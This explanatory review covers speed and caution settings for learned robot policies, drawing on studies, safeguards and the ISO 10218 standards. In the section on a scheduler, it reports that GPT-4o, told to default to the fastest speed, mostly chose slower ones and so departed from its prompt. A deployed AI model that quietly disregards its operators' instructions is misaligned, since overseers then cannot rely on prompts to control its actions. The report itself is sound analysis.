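| 1.5× | 96.6% | 1.36× | 5.7 cm |
| 2× | 88.3% | 1.60× | 7.5 cm |
| 2.5× | 72.8% | 1.58× | 9.5 cm |
| 3× | 56.0% | 1.54× | 11.2 cm |
| 4× | 34.3% | 1.63× | 14.6 cm |

Between 0.5× and 1.5×, the policy succeeded in more than 92% of runs and kept fairly close to the commanded speed. Above 2×, commanding a higher speed no longer made the robot faster. Its actual speed stayed near 1.6×, while the success rate fell from 88.3% to 34.3%.

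Realised speed counts only successful runs, so it leaves out the time lost to failures. If a failed run takes as long as a successful one, the robot would complete about 46% more tasks per hour at 2× than at normal speed, but about 42% fewer than normal at 4×.

The policy had trained on all of these speeds, so a slider that covers only trained values can still include settings at which the robot usually fails. The training examples were also less accurate at the highest speeds. At a target of 4×, the re-timing program produced demonstrations only 3.06 times as fast as the originals.

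### Hesitation and overshoot

Jing and colleagues call the typical failure at very low speeds hesitation. The hand keeps making small movements around the object without grasping it. The robot gets stuck between two stages, such as approaching and gripping, because each movement makes too little progress to reach the next stage. The researchers allowed more steps at slow speeds, so a lack of time doesn't explain these failures.

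At high speeds, the typical failure is overshoot. The policy outputs larger movements than the low-level controller can complete in one step. The hand approaches too fast and passes the object before the policy can correct the motion. It may also knock the object into a position unlike anything in the training data, and the robot rarely recovers.

Jing and colleagues conclude that the controller, rather than the policy, limits the top speed. Their measurements only partly support this. The gap grows almost exactly in proportion to the command, so the controller doesn't fail abruptly at any particular speed. A grasp probably tolerates about the same error in centimetres at any speed, which could explain why success falls so steeply as the gap steadily grows. The researchers used the same controller throughout, so the test can't show how much a faster one would help.

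The controller doesn't account for the hesitation. At 0.25× speed, the gap was less than a quarter of its size at normal speed, but success was about 21 percentage points lower.

### The settings that work may not form one range

Jia and Chen's simulations of the time-aware policy show why it is risky to test only the slowest and fastest settings and assume that everything in between works.

When the arm poured 40 beans after training with one, moderately low time ratios worked best. High ratios spilled beans, and very low ones, though gentler, left some in the cup, which also counted as a failure.

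Opening a drawer with extra friction produced the opposite pattern. The policy did worst at ratios between 0.3 and 0.7 and better towards both ends. Jia and Chen don't explain the dip. A tester who tried only 0.2 and 1 would have missed it, and a user looking for a compromise between fast and gentle would have chosen a ratio in the range where the policy did worst.

The usable range also differs between tasks. Another of Jing and colleagues' policies, trained at seven speeds, succeeded in 97.0% of runs at 2× speed on the ten LIBERO tasks that vary the object. On the ten that vary where things are placed, its success rate fell from 99.2% at normal speed to 78.6% at 2×. The average over all 40 tasks at 2× was 89.4%, so a user relying on it would underestimate success on the first group and overestimate it on the second.

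### A value the policy never trained on

The simplest way to leave the range is to ask for a value that training did not include. In Ma and colleagues' table-tidying test, the policy trained only at normal speed failed in half of its runs when commanded to work at 3× speed. Judging by the partial credit given for each completed stage, the failed runs got about 35% of the way through the task on average.

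An untrained speed can also work better than the normal one. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) tested a policy in simulation that was trained at the recorded pace of its demonstrations. Playing its movements faster raised success from 46.2% at normal speed to 53.3% at an actual speed of 1.9×, with no further gain at higher speeds. This may be because people pause and hesitate while recording demonstrations, so a moderate speed-up removes some wasted motion. Jing and colleagues suggest this explanation for their own policies, which did slightly better at 1.25× or 1.5× than at 1×.

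Legged robots show how far a policy can go before the hardware limits it. In *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning*, Olsen, Pettersen and Alexis (2025) trained a four-legged robot called Jumper to jump to a commanded distance or height. A jump counted as successful if it came within 10 cm of the target.

- **Distance.** Training covered forward jumps of 0.4 to 1.0 metres. In 200 simulated jumps of 0.3 to 1.5 metres, every jump up to 1.4 metres succeeded. The real robot also made a 1.25-metre jump and landed 4 mm from its target.
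- **Height.** Training covered 0.6 to 1.1 metres. In 200 simulated jumps of 0.5 to 1.2 metres, every jump up to 1.1 metres succeeded, but only 91% succeeded overall. If the targets were evenly spaced, more than half of the jumps above 1.1 metres failed.

The distance command had a margin of 40% above the trained maximum, while the height command had almost none. Olsen and colleagues explain that the highest jumps reached the motors' torque limit. A user could not have predicted either margin from the training range alone.

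Motors set a similar limit in *FORGE* (2026), where a humanoid robot commanded to run at 3.0 metres per second reached about 2.8. *FORGE* tested 4.0 metres per second only in simulation, because that speed is close to the limit of the physical robot's motors.

*Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that trained with lower maximum speeds on certain kinds of ground. The researchers removed these limits on the real robot, and it still followed commands to go faster. They had set the limits to keep training stable, so the limits may have been well below what the robot could physically do.

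### A trained value with a new task, load or surface

A policy can fail more often when its surroundings change, even at a familiar setting. Jia and Chen's policy fell from over 99% success in simulation to between 73% and 84% with the extra beans and the altered drawers, even though the researchers picked the best time ratio for each condition afterwards. A user who relied on the simulation figure would have expected far fewer failures.

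Changing the setting sometimes makes up for a new condition. A ratio of 0.5 was enough for the bouncier cubes, and allowing even more time did not help further. No ratio helped as much with the beans or the drawers.

Walking robots give mixed results on new ground:

- The humanoid in *FORGE* trained only on flat ground, but it ran on sloping grass, walked on sand and hopped on one leg there without losing its balance.
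- The humanoid in *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) struggled to step over obstacles higher than 4 cm, which was the greatest unevenness in its training.
- In *Watch Your Step* (2026), a humanoid crossed a 0.55-metre gap and a 0.6-metre drop, both outside its training. Its actual speed differed most from the commanded speed at these unfamiliar obstacles, and it slowed down before the gap.

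*Watch Your Step* suggests that the robot slowed down because its map of the ground was uncertain there. No reward had specifically taught it to do this. The slowdown may have helped it cross safely, but it also made the operator's speed command less effective at the hardest part of the course.

### A change in the middle of a run

A person with a slider can change the setting at any moment, but training often keeps it fixed for a whole run, so the policy is never trained on mid-run changes. Jia and Chen trained this way, and *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) used one speed command for each whole run of its simulated four-legged robots.

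Jia and Chen argue that their policy can handle a new ratio because it changes only how quickly the remaining time falls, and the policy was trained on many different rates. This argument covers the time inputs but not the state of the arm. Suppose a user raises the ratio from 0.2 to 1 halfway through a task. Training included that ratio and that amount of remaining time, but the arm would usually have been moving much faster at that point.

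The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. All 10 of the box handovers described earlier succeeded, on schedules that varied between runs. Jia and Chen report that the policy also adapted when the vehicle's arrival time changed during a run, but the total doesn't show how many of the ten runs included such a change.

They also tested recovery in simulation by pushing a cube with 10 newtons of force just before the arm grasped it. At ratios below 0.5, the policy still finished within 0.32 seconds of its schedule on average. A version trained without the limit on object motion took much longer to recover at ratios above 0.7. A push puts the robot behind schedule, much as a sudden request for speed would, but it doesn't change the ratio.

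The best evidence on speed changes made outside the policy comes from a simulation by Hu and colleagues, in which giving a new random command for every chunk didn't lower the success rate.

### Two settings at once

Two settings that are harmless alone can cause trouble together. Kim, Han and Jung (2026) tested this in *Learning Accurate End-Effector Trajectory Tracking with Inertial Feedback for a Quadruped Manipulator*, using an arm mounted on a four-legged robot. A conventional controller moves the arm's hand along a commanded route, and a learned policy adds small corrections. In training, the hand's top speed was between 0.05 and 0.10 metres per second, and its top acceleration between 0.5 and 3.0 metres per second squared.

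The table shows the hand's typical distance from its commanded position on the real robot, measured by external cameras.

| Top speed | Top acceleration | Error with learned corrections | Error without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m/s (trained) | 0.5 m/s² (trained) | 11.5 mm | 13.9 mm |
| 0.20 m/s (untrained) | 0.5 m/s² (trained) | 13.0 mm | 17.5 mm |
| 0.05 m/s (trained) | 4.0 m/s² (untrained) | 10.4 mm | 15.1 mm |
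| 0.20 m/s (untrained) | 4.0 m/s² (untrained) | 21.7 mm | 25.9 mm |

Raising only the top speed from 0.05 to 0.20 metres per second, twice the trained maximum, added 1.5 mm to the error. Raising only the acceleration added nothing, but raising both added about 10 mm. The conventional controller, which uses no learning, showed the same pattern, so much of the problem probably lies in the robot's mechanics. Each row comes from a single route, and differences between the routes may account for some of the difference in error.

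The corrections also became less useful well beyond the trained range. Within that range, they reduced the error by 17% to 28%. At a top speed of 0.30 metres per second, three times the trained maximum, they reduced it by only 5% to 9%. The robot didn't perform worse with the policy than with its conventional controller alone, perhaps because the policy could only adjust that controller's commands, not replace them.

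Olsen and colleagues' jumping robot may show a similar effect. Straight simulated jumps succeeded up to 1.4 metres, but when the robot also had to jump up to 0.35 metres sideways, seven jumps failed, all with a forward distance of 1.4 metres. The robot fell short in five and never took off in the other two. The researchers attribute the failures to the distance alone, and seven failures are too few to rule that out.

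Combining settings is a particular problem for humanoids because the settings act through the same joints. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that one joint motion can affect forward movement, turning, balance, foot clearance and posture all at once. Developers can include difficult combinations in training. In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, 20% of the training commands combine the maximum forward, sideways and turning speeds.

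### How many trials does a setting need?

A perfect score in a short test still leaves room for a high failure rate. If a robot fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With any higher failure rate, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time.

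| Successes without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |

Jia and Chen's 10 successful handovers are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. When they pushed the box, the policy succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, so its failure rate could be as high as 61%. Even with a perfect score in Ma and colleagues' 20 trials, the failure rate could still be 14%.

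Showing that a setting fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the total rises to 473. Each setting needs its own runs, because the dip in the drawer results shows that good scores at neighbouring settings don't guarantee a good score in between.

Jia and Chen's arrow keys change the time ratio in steps of 0.1, which gives nine values from 0.2 to 1. Testing all nine to this standard takes 2,691 faultless runs for one task. Opening the drawer takes about 7 seconds at a ratio of 1 and should take 35 seconds at 0.2, so the arm would be moving for about 11 hours, not counting the time to close the drawer after each run. A heavier drawer would need its own set of runs, and adding a second setting with five values would multiply the number of runs by five.

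Failure rates are easier to measure in simulation. In *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026), a simulated humanoid fell in 21 of 1,024 runs with varied speed commands, which puts its average failure rate below about 3% at 95% confidence. The rate could still be much higher at the fastest commands.

A simulated result also holds for the real robot only as far as the simulator is accurate. In all eight conditions that Kim, Han and Jung tested, their policy's error was larger on the real robot than in simulation. It was more than three times as large in the slowest and gentlest condition, where one might expect the best match.

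## How can a user's setting be kept within safe limits?

Developers can cap the user's setting, limit how quickly it changes, lower the cap near contact, monitor for signs of failure, and add an independent layer that limits the robot's speed and force whatever the policy outputs. The first four safeguards mostly protect the task, while the independent layer protects people by measuring where they are or limiting how hard the robot can push against them.

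### A hard cap

A hard cap replaces any request above a fixed maximum with that maximum. In Jing and colleagues' test of extreme speeds, the arm's actual speed stopped rising once the commanded speed reached about 2×. A cap at that point would have excluded the settings that failed most often without slowing the arm. A cap of 1.5× would have made the arm about 15% slower than at 2× but raised its success rate from 88% to 97%.

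Computing delay sets a cap of its own, because a fast robot can run out of planned movements before the policy has computed new ones. Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAIL*, describe a method of running policies faster than their demonstrations. They calculate the shortest time that each step can last:

shortest step = delay / (steps predicted − steps carried over from the previous chunk)

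Suppose the delay is 0.24 seconds and the policy predicts 16 steps, 4 of which repeat the end of the previous chunk. Each of the 12 new steps must then last at least 0.24 / 12 = 0.02 seconds. If a step normally lasts 0.05 seconds, the robot can move at most 2.5 times as fast as normal. SAIL always caps the robot's speed at this limit.

Some robots also need a minimum setting, since very slow or very cautious settings can fail too. With Jia and Chen's heavier-friction drawer, the policy did worst in the middle of its range, so a list of permitted values would work better there than a maximum.

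A speed cap doesn't adjust to changes in the task, such as a heavier load. If it is set as a multiple of the normal pace, it also doesn't directly limit metres per second. Any cap works only if users can't casually remove it. According to the American National Standards Institute's article *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the international standard for industrial robots calls for a mode selector that locks in each position, or an alternative such as access codes. A developer could protect a speed cap in the same way.

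### A limit on how fast the setting may change

Suppose a user knocks a slider from 0.5× to 2×, and the program lets the setting rise by at most 0.5× per second. The robot takes three seconds to reach the new speed, so the user has time to undo the mistake. The gradual change also avoids a sudden jolt to whatever the robot is holding.

A limit on how quickly a robot's speed can change should apply only to speeding up. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses such a limit in a controller that slows an arm when someone comes near. The arm's pace along its route can rise by at most 100% of normal per second, so returning from a near standstill to full pace takes at least a second. Slowing down is limited only by how hard the motors can brake.

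Changing the setting gradually doesn't make the final setting safer. A policy that fails in most runs at 4× will still do so if the user takes ten seconds to reach that speed. There is also little evidence that gradual changes help the robot do its task, because Hu and colleagues' simulated arm performed well with a random new speed for every chunk. The main benefit is probably that people near the robot have time to notice it speeding up.

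### Lower caps near contact

A single cap for the whole task is a poor compromise, since a speed that suits open space may be too fast for a grasp. FreeSpeed slows down at turns for this reason. SAIL uses other signs of delicate work and combines four parts:

1. **Consistent movements.** The program steers each new chunk to continue smoothly from the previous one. It stops steering if the arm has fallen too far behind its target, because the previous chunk is then a poor guide.
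2. **Reachable targets.** As in RACE, the policy predicts positions that the arm actually reached, and a stiffer controller follows them.
3. **Two speeds.** The program uses a slow preset speed for critical movements and a fast one for everything else.
4. **Scheduling.** The arm continues with the previous chunk while the policy computes the next one, and the program discards movements that are out of date.

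The program can recognise a critical movement by checking whether the gripper will open or close in the predicted chunk. Alternatively, the developers can mark geometrically complex stretches of the demonstrations, and the policy learns to predict whether the robot is in such a stretch.

Arachchige and colleagues tested SAIL on 12 tasks, five in simulation and seven on real robots. The table compares SAIL with simply speeding up the robot, using only the real-robot results. Each method ran 10 times per task with a commanded speed of 5×, and all speeds are relative to the demonstrations.

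| Task | Success, plain | Success, SAIL | Realised speed, plain | Realised speed, SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1.85× | 1.76× |
| Wiping a board | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2.34× | 3.26× |
| Baking | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2.26× | 2.54× |
| Folding cloth | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2.08× | 2.22× |
| Plating fruit | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.66× | 2.67× |
| Packing chicken | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1.25× | 2.30× |
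| Serving with two arms | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1.43× | 2.39× |

SAIL succeeded in 48 of 70 runs and plain speeding up in 34, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's headline figure of up to 3.2 times the demonstration speed comes from wiping, the only task where SAIL succeeded less often than plain speeding up. Arachchige and colleagues suspect that the stiff controller couldn't adjust to constant contact at high speed. A check for gripper changes wouldn't help with wiping, because the gripper stays closed throughout.

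The real robots didn't run at normal speed for comparison, so we can't tell how much the extra speed reduced their success. In simulation, removing the automatic slowing reduced success by up to 31%. Slowing also removes much of the speed gain on precise tasks. When fitting a nut onto a peg, SAIL succeeded in 86% of runs but was only 1.18 times as fast as the demonstrations.

*SpeedTuning* describes a small network that learns by trial and error when to slow the robot down, while the original policy stays the same. Every 10 steps, the network picks a speed from a fixed list. It receives one reward for finishing the task and another that grows with the square of the speed. Before training, the developers choose how much weight each reward gets.

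The network made the original policy more than 2.4 times as fast on six tasks, three of them on real robots. Success on the real-robot tasks fell slightly, possibly because training stopped early. When pouring almonds, the robot opened the lid quickly, slowed down to pour and then sped up again. When throwing away a tea bag, it worked at twice the normal speed to catch the swinging tag and at four times the normal speed to drop the bag in the bin.

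This network learns caution only from failures at the task. If the arm swings close to someone's face and still pours the almonds, the network gets the full reward. A developer could let users remove the fastest speeds from the list, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Comparing movements before choosing a speed

A program can also look at what the robot would do at each speed before it picks one. In GigaWorld-Policy-0.6, Ma and colleagues have the policy propose a separate chunk for 1×, 2× and 3× from the same camera images. They describe two ways to choose between the chunks:

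- **Fixed bounds.** The program picks the fastest chunk whose movements, rotations and hand changes all stay within set limits. If the fast chunks exceed the limits, it falls back to a slower one.
- **Task context.** A selector also considers the instruction, the distance to objects, the expected progress and recent speeds. It returns a speed and a confidence score. If the score is too low, the robot keeps its previous speed.

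The fixed bounds can catch a sudden large movement that a speed label alone wouldn't reveal, but the reported test covers only the context-based selector. With the selector, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on the table-tidying task and worked 1.71 times as fast as normal. At a fixed 2× command, it succeeded in 18 trials and was 1.51 times as fast. The selector saved time, but one extra success doesn't show that it was more reliable.

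Keeping the previous speed when the selector's confidence is low is questionable, because a robot moving at 3× when the scene becomes hard to interpret will continue at 3×. Falling back to the slowest reliable speed would be safer, though the robot would lose time whenever the selector's confidence was needlessly low.

### A scheduler that didn't follow its prompt

Jing and colleagues let GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, set the speed of their Franka arm. After every two chunks, the model received pictures from two cameras and chose 0.75×, 1×, 1.25× or 1.5×. The arm succeeded in 96% of runs, compared with 88% at the best fixed speed, and its actual speed averaged 1.21×.

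With 50 runs each, those rates would mean 48 successes instead of 44, which could easily be chance. The arm also had to wait for GPT-4o's answers. If the researchers measured speed in steps, as they did in simulation, the 1.21× figure leaves out these waits.

The prompt made 1.5× speed the default, reserved 1× for precise contact, and instructed GPT-4o to prefer the faster option when unsure. GPT-4o nevertheless chose 1× or 1.25× in the vast majority of cases and rarely chose 1.5×. Jing and colleagues report that it recognised the stages of the task reliably, so misreading the pictures probably doesn't explain its choices.

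This departure was in the safer direction, but it shows that a prompt controls speed only weakly. A model that is slower than its prompt suggests on one task might be faster on another. Jing and colleagues didn't try a neutral or a cautious prompt, so we can't tell from their test whether the wording had any effect.

The list of four speeds was a more dependable safeguard because, whatever GPT-4o answered, the arm could work only at speeds that training had covered and that had succeeded in most tests. The list matters even more when developers replace the scheduler, which they can do without retraining the policy, because a newer model that followed the same prompt more closely would make the arm faster even if nobody had changed a setting.

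### Monitors that predict failure

Caps and schedulers address common problems, while a monitor checks the current run for signs of trouble. The first part of SAIL includes a simple monitor that measures tracking error, the distance between where the robot's hand should be and where it is. Arachchige and colleagues found that a large error is a useful sign that the policy's inputs have become unfamiliar.

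SAIL uses this sign only to change how it predicts the next chunk, but a developer could also use it to lower the user's speed setting. The sign would show when the arm can't keep up, but not when it accurately follows a bad plan. It could also come too late. In one simulated task, the arm's momentum sometimes threw a can out of the workspace, and a warning would not help once the can was in the air.

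A monitor can also be too slow. If it relies on a new camera image every 0.5 seconds and the hand moves at 0.5 metres per second, the hand travels 25 cm between checks. Tracking error is better in this respect because the low-level controller can measure it much more often.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of runs, and a monitor catches 90% of failures but raises an alarm in 10% of good runs. In 1,000 runs, it gives 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones, so one alarm in 12 is real. A user who sees this many false alarms may start to ignore every alarm. The false alarm rate can also rise on new tasks, as it did in Li, Tan and colleagues' experiment with reworded instructions.

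### An independent layer that keeps its distance

Speed and separation monitoring works independently of the policy and needs no knowledge of its task, whereas the safeguards described so far rely on one or the other. It measures the distance between the robot and any person nearby, calculates the highest safe speed, and slows or stops the robot if the policy exceeds that speed.

The calculation starts from the protective separation distance, which *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* defines as the minimum distance that lets the robot stop before it hits someone. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people:

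S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first three terms are the distance the person covers, the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, and the distance it covers while braking. C allows for the person's reach, and the two Z terms allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

This simplified example leaves out the last three terms. A person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared.

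| Robot speed | Person walks | Robot moves before braking | Robot moves while braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.36 m | 0.03 m | 0.02 m | 0.40 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.05 m | 0.06 m | 0.67 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.96 m | 0.10 m | 0.25 m | 1.31 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.76 m | 0.20 m | 1.00 m | 2.96 m |

For example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.5 seconds to brake. The reaction time adds 0.1 seconds, so the person walks for 0.6 seconds and covers 0.96 metres before the robot stops. The person accounts for most of the distance in every row, because they keep walking while the robot stops, and a faster robot takes longer to stop. A real installation needs more space. Parma and colleagues add a margin of 0.25 metres, which would raise the middle two distances to 0.92 and 1.56 metres.

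The layer uses the same formula in reverse to calculate the robot's maximum speed from the person's distance. In the simplified example, the limit is about 0.77 metres per second when the person is 1 metre away. A user could set the slider to 1.5 metres per second, but the robot wouldn't reach that speed until the person was about 2.1 metres away.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler version with a laser scanner and two zones. The robot runs at its normal speed while the outer zone is empty, slows steadily as someone crosses that zone, and stops when they enter the inner one. The program slows the robot by scaling its normal speed, so a user who raised that speed would also make the robot faster near people. The zones therefore have to be large enough for the fastest setting the user can choose.

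### What the independent layer costs and misses

Stopping whenever someone comes close can make a robot very slow. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm working near a moving person for 15,000 seconds. With a conventional layer that could only slow it along its route, the arm averaged 15% of its normal pace and completed 41 laps. With a controller that could also steer it away from the person, the arm completed 994 laps but strayed further from its route. Their preferred controller, which both slows and steers the arm, reduced the average deviation by 63%.

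Steering is riskier with a learned policy, because leaving the usual route can put it in situations unlike those it was trained on. Even after a simple stop, Jia and Chen's time-aware policy might hurry to get back on schedule, as it does after a push, when someone has just been close to the arm. A developer could prevent this by pausing the policy's internal clock during the stop.

The layer can also fail if its sensors miss a person behind a shelf, or if someone runs and covers more ground than the formula allows for. It doesn't protect objects, so a robot that keeps a safe distance from everyone can still spill a drink.

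### What the robot standards require

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots, and its second part covers complete installations. In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) moved most of the requirements from ISO/TS 15066 into this part. The standard's annex on separation distance is binding, but its annex on contact limits is guidance.

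IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the standards committees, explains the main requirements:

- **Reduced speed.** Every installation must have a function that limits the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm per second. The robot may go faster when this function is off.
- **Contact force.** If a person and a robot may touch, the limits depend on whether the robot clamps a body part or only pushes it away. Force limits matter most for broad surfaces such as the robot's arm, and pressure limits for sharp edges.
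- **Reliability.** By default, the reduced-speed function must meet performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A designer can choose a different level after a more detailed risk assessment.

Testing alone could hardly show that a learned policy meets the reliability requirement. Showing with 95% confidence that its rate of dangerous failures is low enough would take about three million hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years of continuous operation. For a simple speed limiter, engineers can instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of its parts. This is a strong reason to keep the limiter separate from the policy.

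Contact limits are harder to apply to a robot that handles many objects. A spoon and a knife can press on someone's hand with the same force, but the knife produces far more pressure. ISO therefore bases safety assessment on the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task, and avoids the term "collaborative robot". This assessment is harder for a policy that can pick up almost anything, because it has no single application.

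*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new edition also covers misuse a designer could reasonably foresee. It is easy to foresee that a user will push a speed slider to its maximum, whatever legal duties follow from that. However, the standard applies only to workplaces that keep the public out. It excludes household robots, service robots that the public can approach, and the hazards of an arm moving around on a mobile base. Many robots that might have a simple speed slider for untrained users are therefore outside its scope.

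### May the system override the user?

Existing designs differ in how much control they give the user. SpeedTuning gives the user none while the robot works. Jing and colleagues let users choose the speed, but advise against an extreme speed for a whole task and prefer to vary the speed by stage. FreeSpeed accepts any command but departs from it at turns. An independent safety layer leaves the user's setting in place until someone is too close.

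A robot has the strongest reason to go slower than the user asked when other people are nearby, since they didn't choose the setting and may not know what it is. Another reason is that the user can't react within a tenth of a second. But the user may know something the robot doesn't. In Jia and Chen's pouring trial, a system that refused to speed up would have left the beans stuck in the cup.

Overly strict limits can also encourage workarounds, such as switching off a speed limit that constantly interrupts harmless work. Similarly, some operators of industrial robots use the emergency stop for ordinary stops. According to IBF Solutions, the new standard requires a separate normal stop partly to reduce this misuse.

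Going faster or taking more risk than the user asked for is harder to justify, but there are arguments for it. Jing and colleagues found that their simulated arm was less reliable at 0.25× than at 0.5×, and they suggest a default slightly above 1×. One could reasonably infer that a user who asks for 0.25× wants the task done well, and that 0.5× would do it better.

The user may have asked for slow movement for another reason, such as a child in the room or a nervous patient, which the robot may be unable to detect. Wrongly slowing down usually wastes time or makes the task fail, while wrongly speeding up can injure someone. This supports letting a system slow down on its own but requiring the user's agreement to speed up.

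The rule has exceptions because slowing down isn't always safer. A legged robot that slows down in the middle of a jump may fall, and an arm that pauses while pouring may overfill the cup. In such cases the system should finish the movement first, unless a person is in danger.

A system can also refuse a setting openly instead of quietly replacing it. Before starting, it could tell the user that the task is unreliable at 0.25× and offer 0.5×. The user could accept, choose another speed or cancel the task. This works for choices made in advance, but asking is too slow when a person steps in front of a moving arm, so the independent layer has to act without asking in that case.

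## How much control does such a setting give a person?

A speed or caution setting lets a person change one aspect of how a robot works. The developers decide what "faster" or "more cautious" means for that robot, and a change usually takes effect with the policy's next prediction. This gives the person more control than an ordinary learned policy does, but less than they might expect from a slider.

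The best argument for such a setting is that it needs no retraining. Jia and Chen explain that when the real world differs from the simulation, engineers usually measure the real objects again, correct the simulation and train the policy further, and each new difference may require another round. With a time ratio, the person who needs the change can make it without calling a developer. They can also undo it, because the policy's weights stay the same, whereas further training might alter behaviour the user liked.

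The developer still has to do the work in advance, because the ratio has an effect only if training gave it one.

Supporters also make three claims that are each only partly true: that the effect is visible at once, that people understand what the setting means, and that it can correct a robot that is doing the right task in the wrong way.

### Correcting the manner of a task

A setting can correct a fault only if the user knows which way to move it. In Jia and Chen's trials, the user had to raise the ratio to free the stuck beans but lower it to start opening the drawer. Someone who always slows the robot down when something goes wrong would have got the drawer opening but left the beans in the cup. The setting also cannot correct some faults, such as picking up the wrong mug, which a lower speed would only delay.

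The user also needs enough time to adjust the setting. At a ratio of 1, the real arm put a cube in a box in just over three seconds. Going from 1 to 0.5 takes five key presses, and the arm may have dropped the cube by then. Corrections are easier in long tasks, or in repeated ones where the user can watch one run and adjust the next.

People may not notice small corrections. *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers* (Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that people notice a change in a robot's speed only when it reaches about 25% to 30%. A single key press from 1 to 0.9 is well below that, so a user who sees no effect might keep pressing and end up with a bigger change than they wanted.

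### What does "slower" mean?

A person may want a robot to go slower for less noise, a gentler grip, more time to step in or more distance from a child, but they can't specify which with a single number. Lowering the time ratio made Jia and Chen's arm quieter and gentler, but its training didn't cover distance from people.

The same word can have different effects in two versions of one system. In simulation, Lee and colleagues apply "slowly" only to changes in the hand's position, so a hand tipping a cup still turns as fast as before. On their real arm, they scale the joints' movements and the limits on their motion, which slows turning too. A user couldn't tell from the word whether turning would slow down.

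Lee and colleagues' simulated arm both completed the task and followed the requested tempo in 82.0% of runs when the instruction used "quickly" or "slowly", and in 72.9% when it used other wording such as "swiftly" and "carefully". The program also detected a tempo in 2 of 40 instructions that didn't contain one, so a robot may occasionally change its speed when nobody wanted it to.

Oechsner and colleagues' experiment shows why a single setting may not give a person enough control. A robot arm on a ceiling rail brought objects to 48 people in a laboratory kitchen. Participants used one slider to set the arm's speed, from 44 to 76 cm per second, and another to set how close it came to them. They repeated the approach until both settings felt comfortable. Each person did this for nine objects, from a sponge to a chef's knife, and three times with an empty gripper.

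People wanted dangerous objects to arrive more slowly and stop farther away. Straight lines fitted to each preference, using ratings of how dangerous the objects seemed, give a speed of about 73 cm per second and a distance of 16 cm for the sponge, and 66 cm per second and 25 cm for the knife. The preferred speed was only 9% lower for the knife, but the preferred distance was more than 50% greater, and a slider for speed alone could not have made that larger change.

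The difference in speed may be too small because local rules limited the arm to 76 cm per second, and people often chose speeds near that limit for harmless objects. Participants also pressed a button on the arm instead of taking the object from it.

Participants' preferences depended on more than how dangerous the object was. They chose slightly slower and more distant approaches when the gripper was empty than when it held a harmless object, and several said that the empty gripper "looks a bit like it's going to choke you". A program that set the speed from a list of dangerous objects would not account for this preference.

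### How soon does a new setting act?

A policy that predicts chunks of movement can't respond to a new setting until its next prediction. Jing and colleagues' real arm carries out 10 movements between predictions. If a robot makes 20 movements a second, those 10 take half a second, and a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels half a metre in that time. A user who moves the slider at a random moment waits a quarter of a second on average, but in an emergency the wait could be as long as half a second.

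The wait is longer if the robot computes its next chunk while it is still moving. Suppose the computation takes 0.24 seconds and the user moves the slider just after it starts. The next chunk will still follow the old setting, so the new setting takes effect after 0.24 + 0.5 = 0.74 seconds.

The table compares the longest waits. The last three rows assume 20 movements a second.

| Design | Longest wait | Distance at 1 m/s |
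|---|---|---|
| Time ratio, arm movements | 0.05 s | 5 cm |
| Time ratio, opening or closing the gripper | 0.5 s | 50 cm |
| New chunk every 10 movements | 0.5 s | 50 cm |
| The same, with 0.24 s of computing during movement | 0.74 s | 74 cm |
| Scheduler that picks a speed every 20 movements | 1 s | 1 m |

The first two rows differ because Jia and Chen's policy updates the gripper only twice a second. The last row is for Jing and colleagues' GPT-4o scheduler and leaves out the time GPT-4o took to respond.

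A user may not be able to change a spoken setting during a task. Lee and colleagues' program reads each instruction once and stores the tempo. If a user said "slowly" halfway through, the program would have to process it as a new instruction, which Lee and colleagues didn't test.

Even when the new setting takes effect, it only slows the robot. Going from "quickly" to "slowly" changes Lee and colleagues' multiplier from 1.3 to 0.7. A hand moving at 1 metre per second would slow to about 0.54 metres per second if it followed the change exactly. The person also has to notice the danger and reach the slider. If that takes one second, the hand travels a metre before the setting changes.

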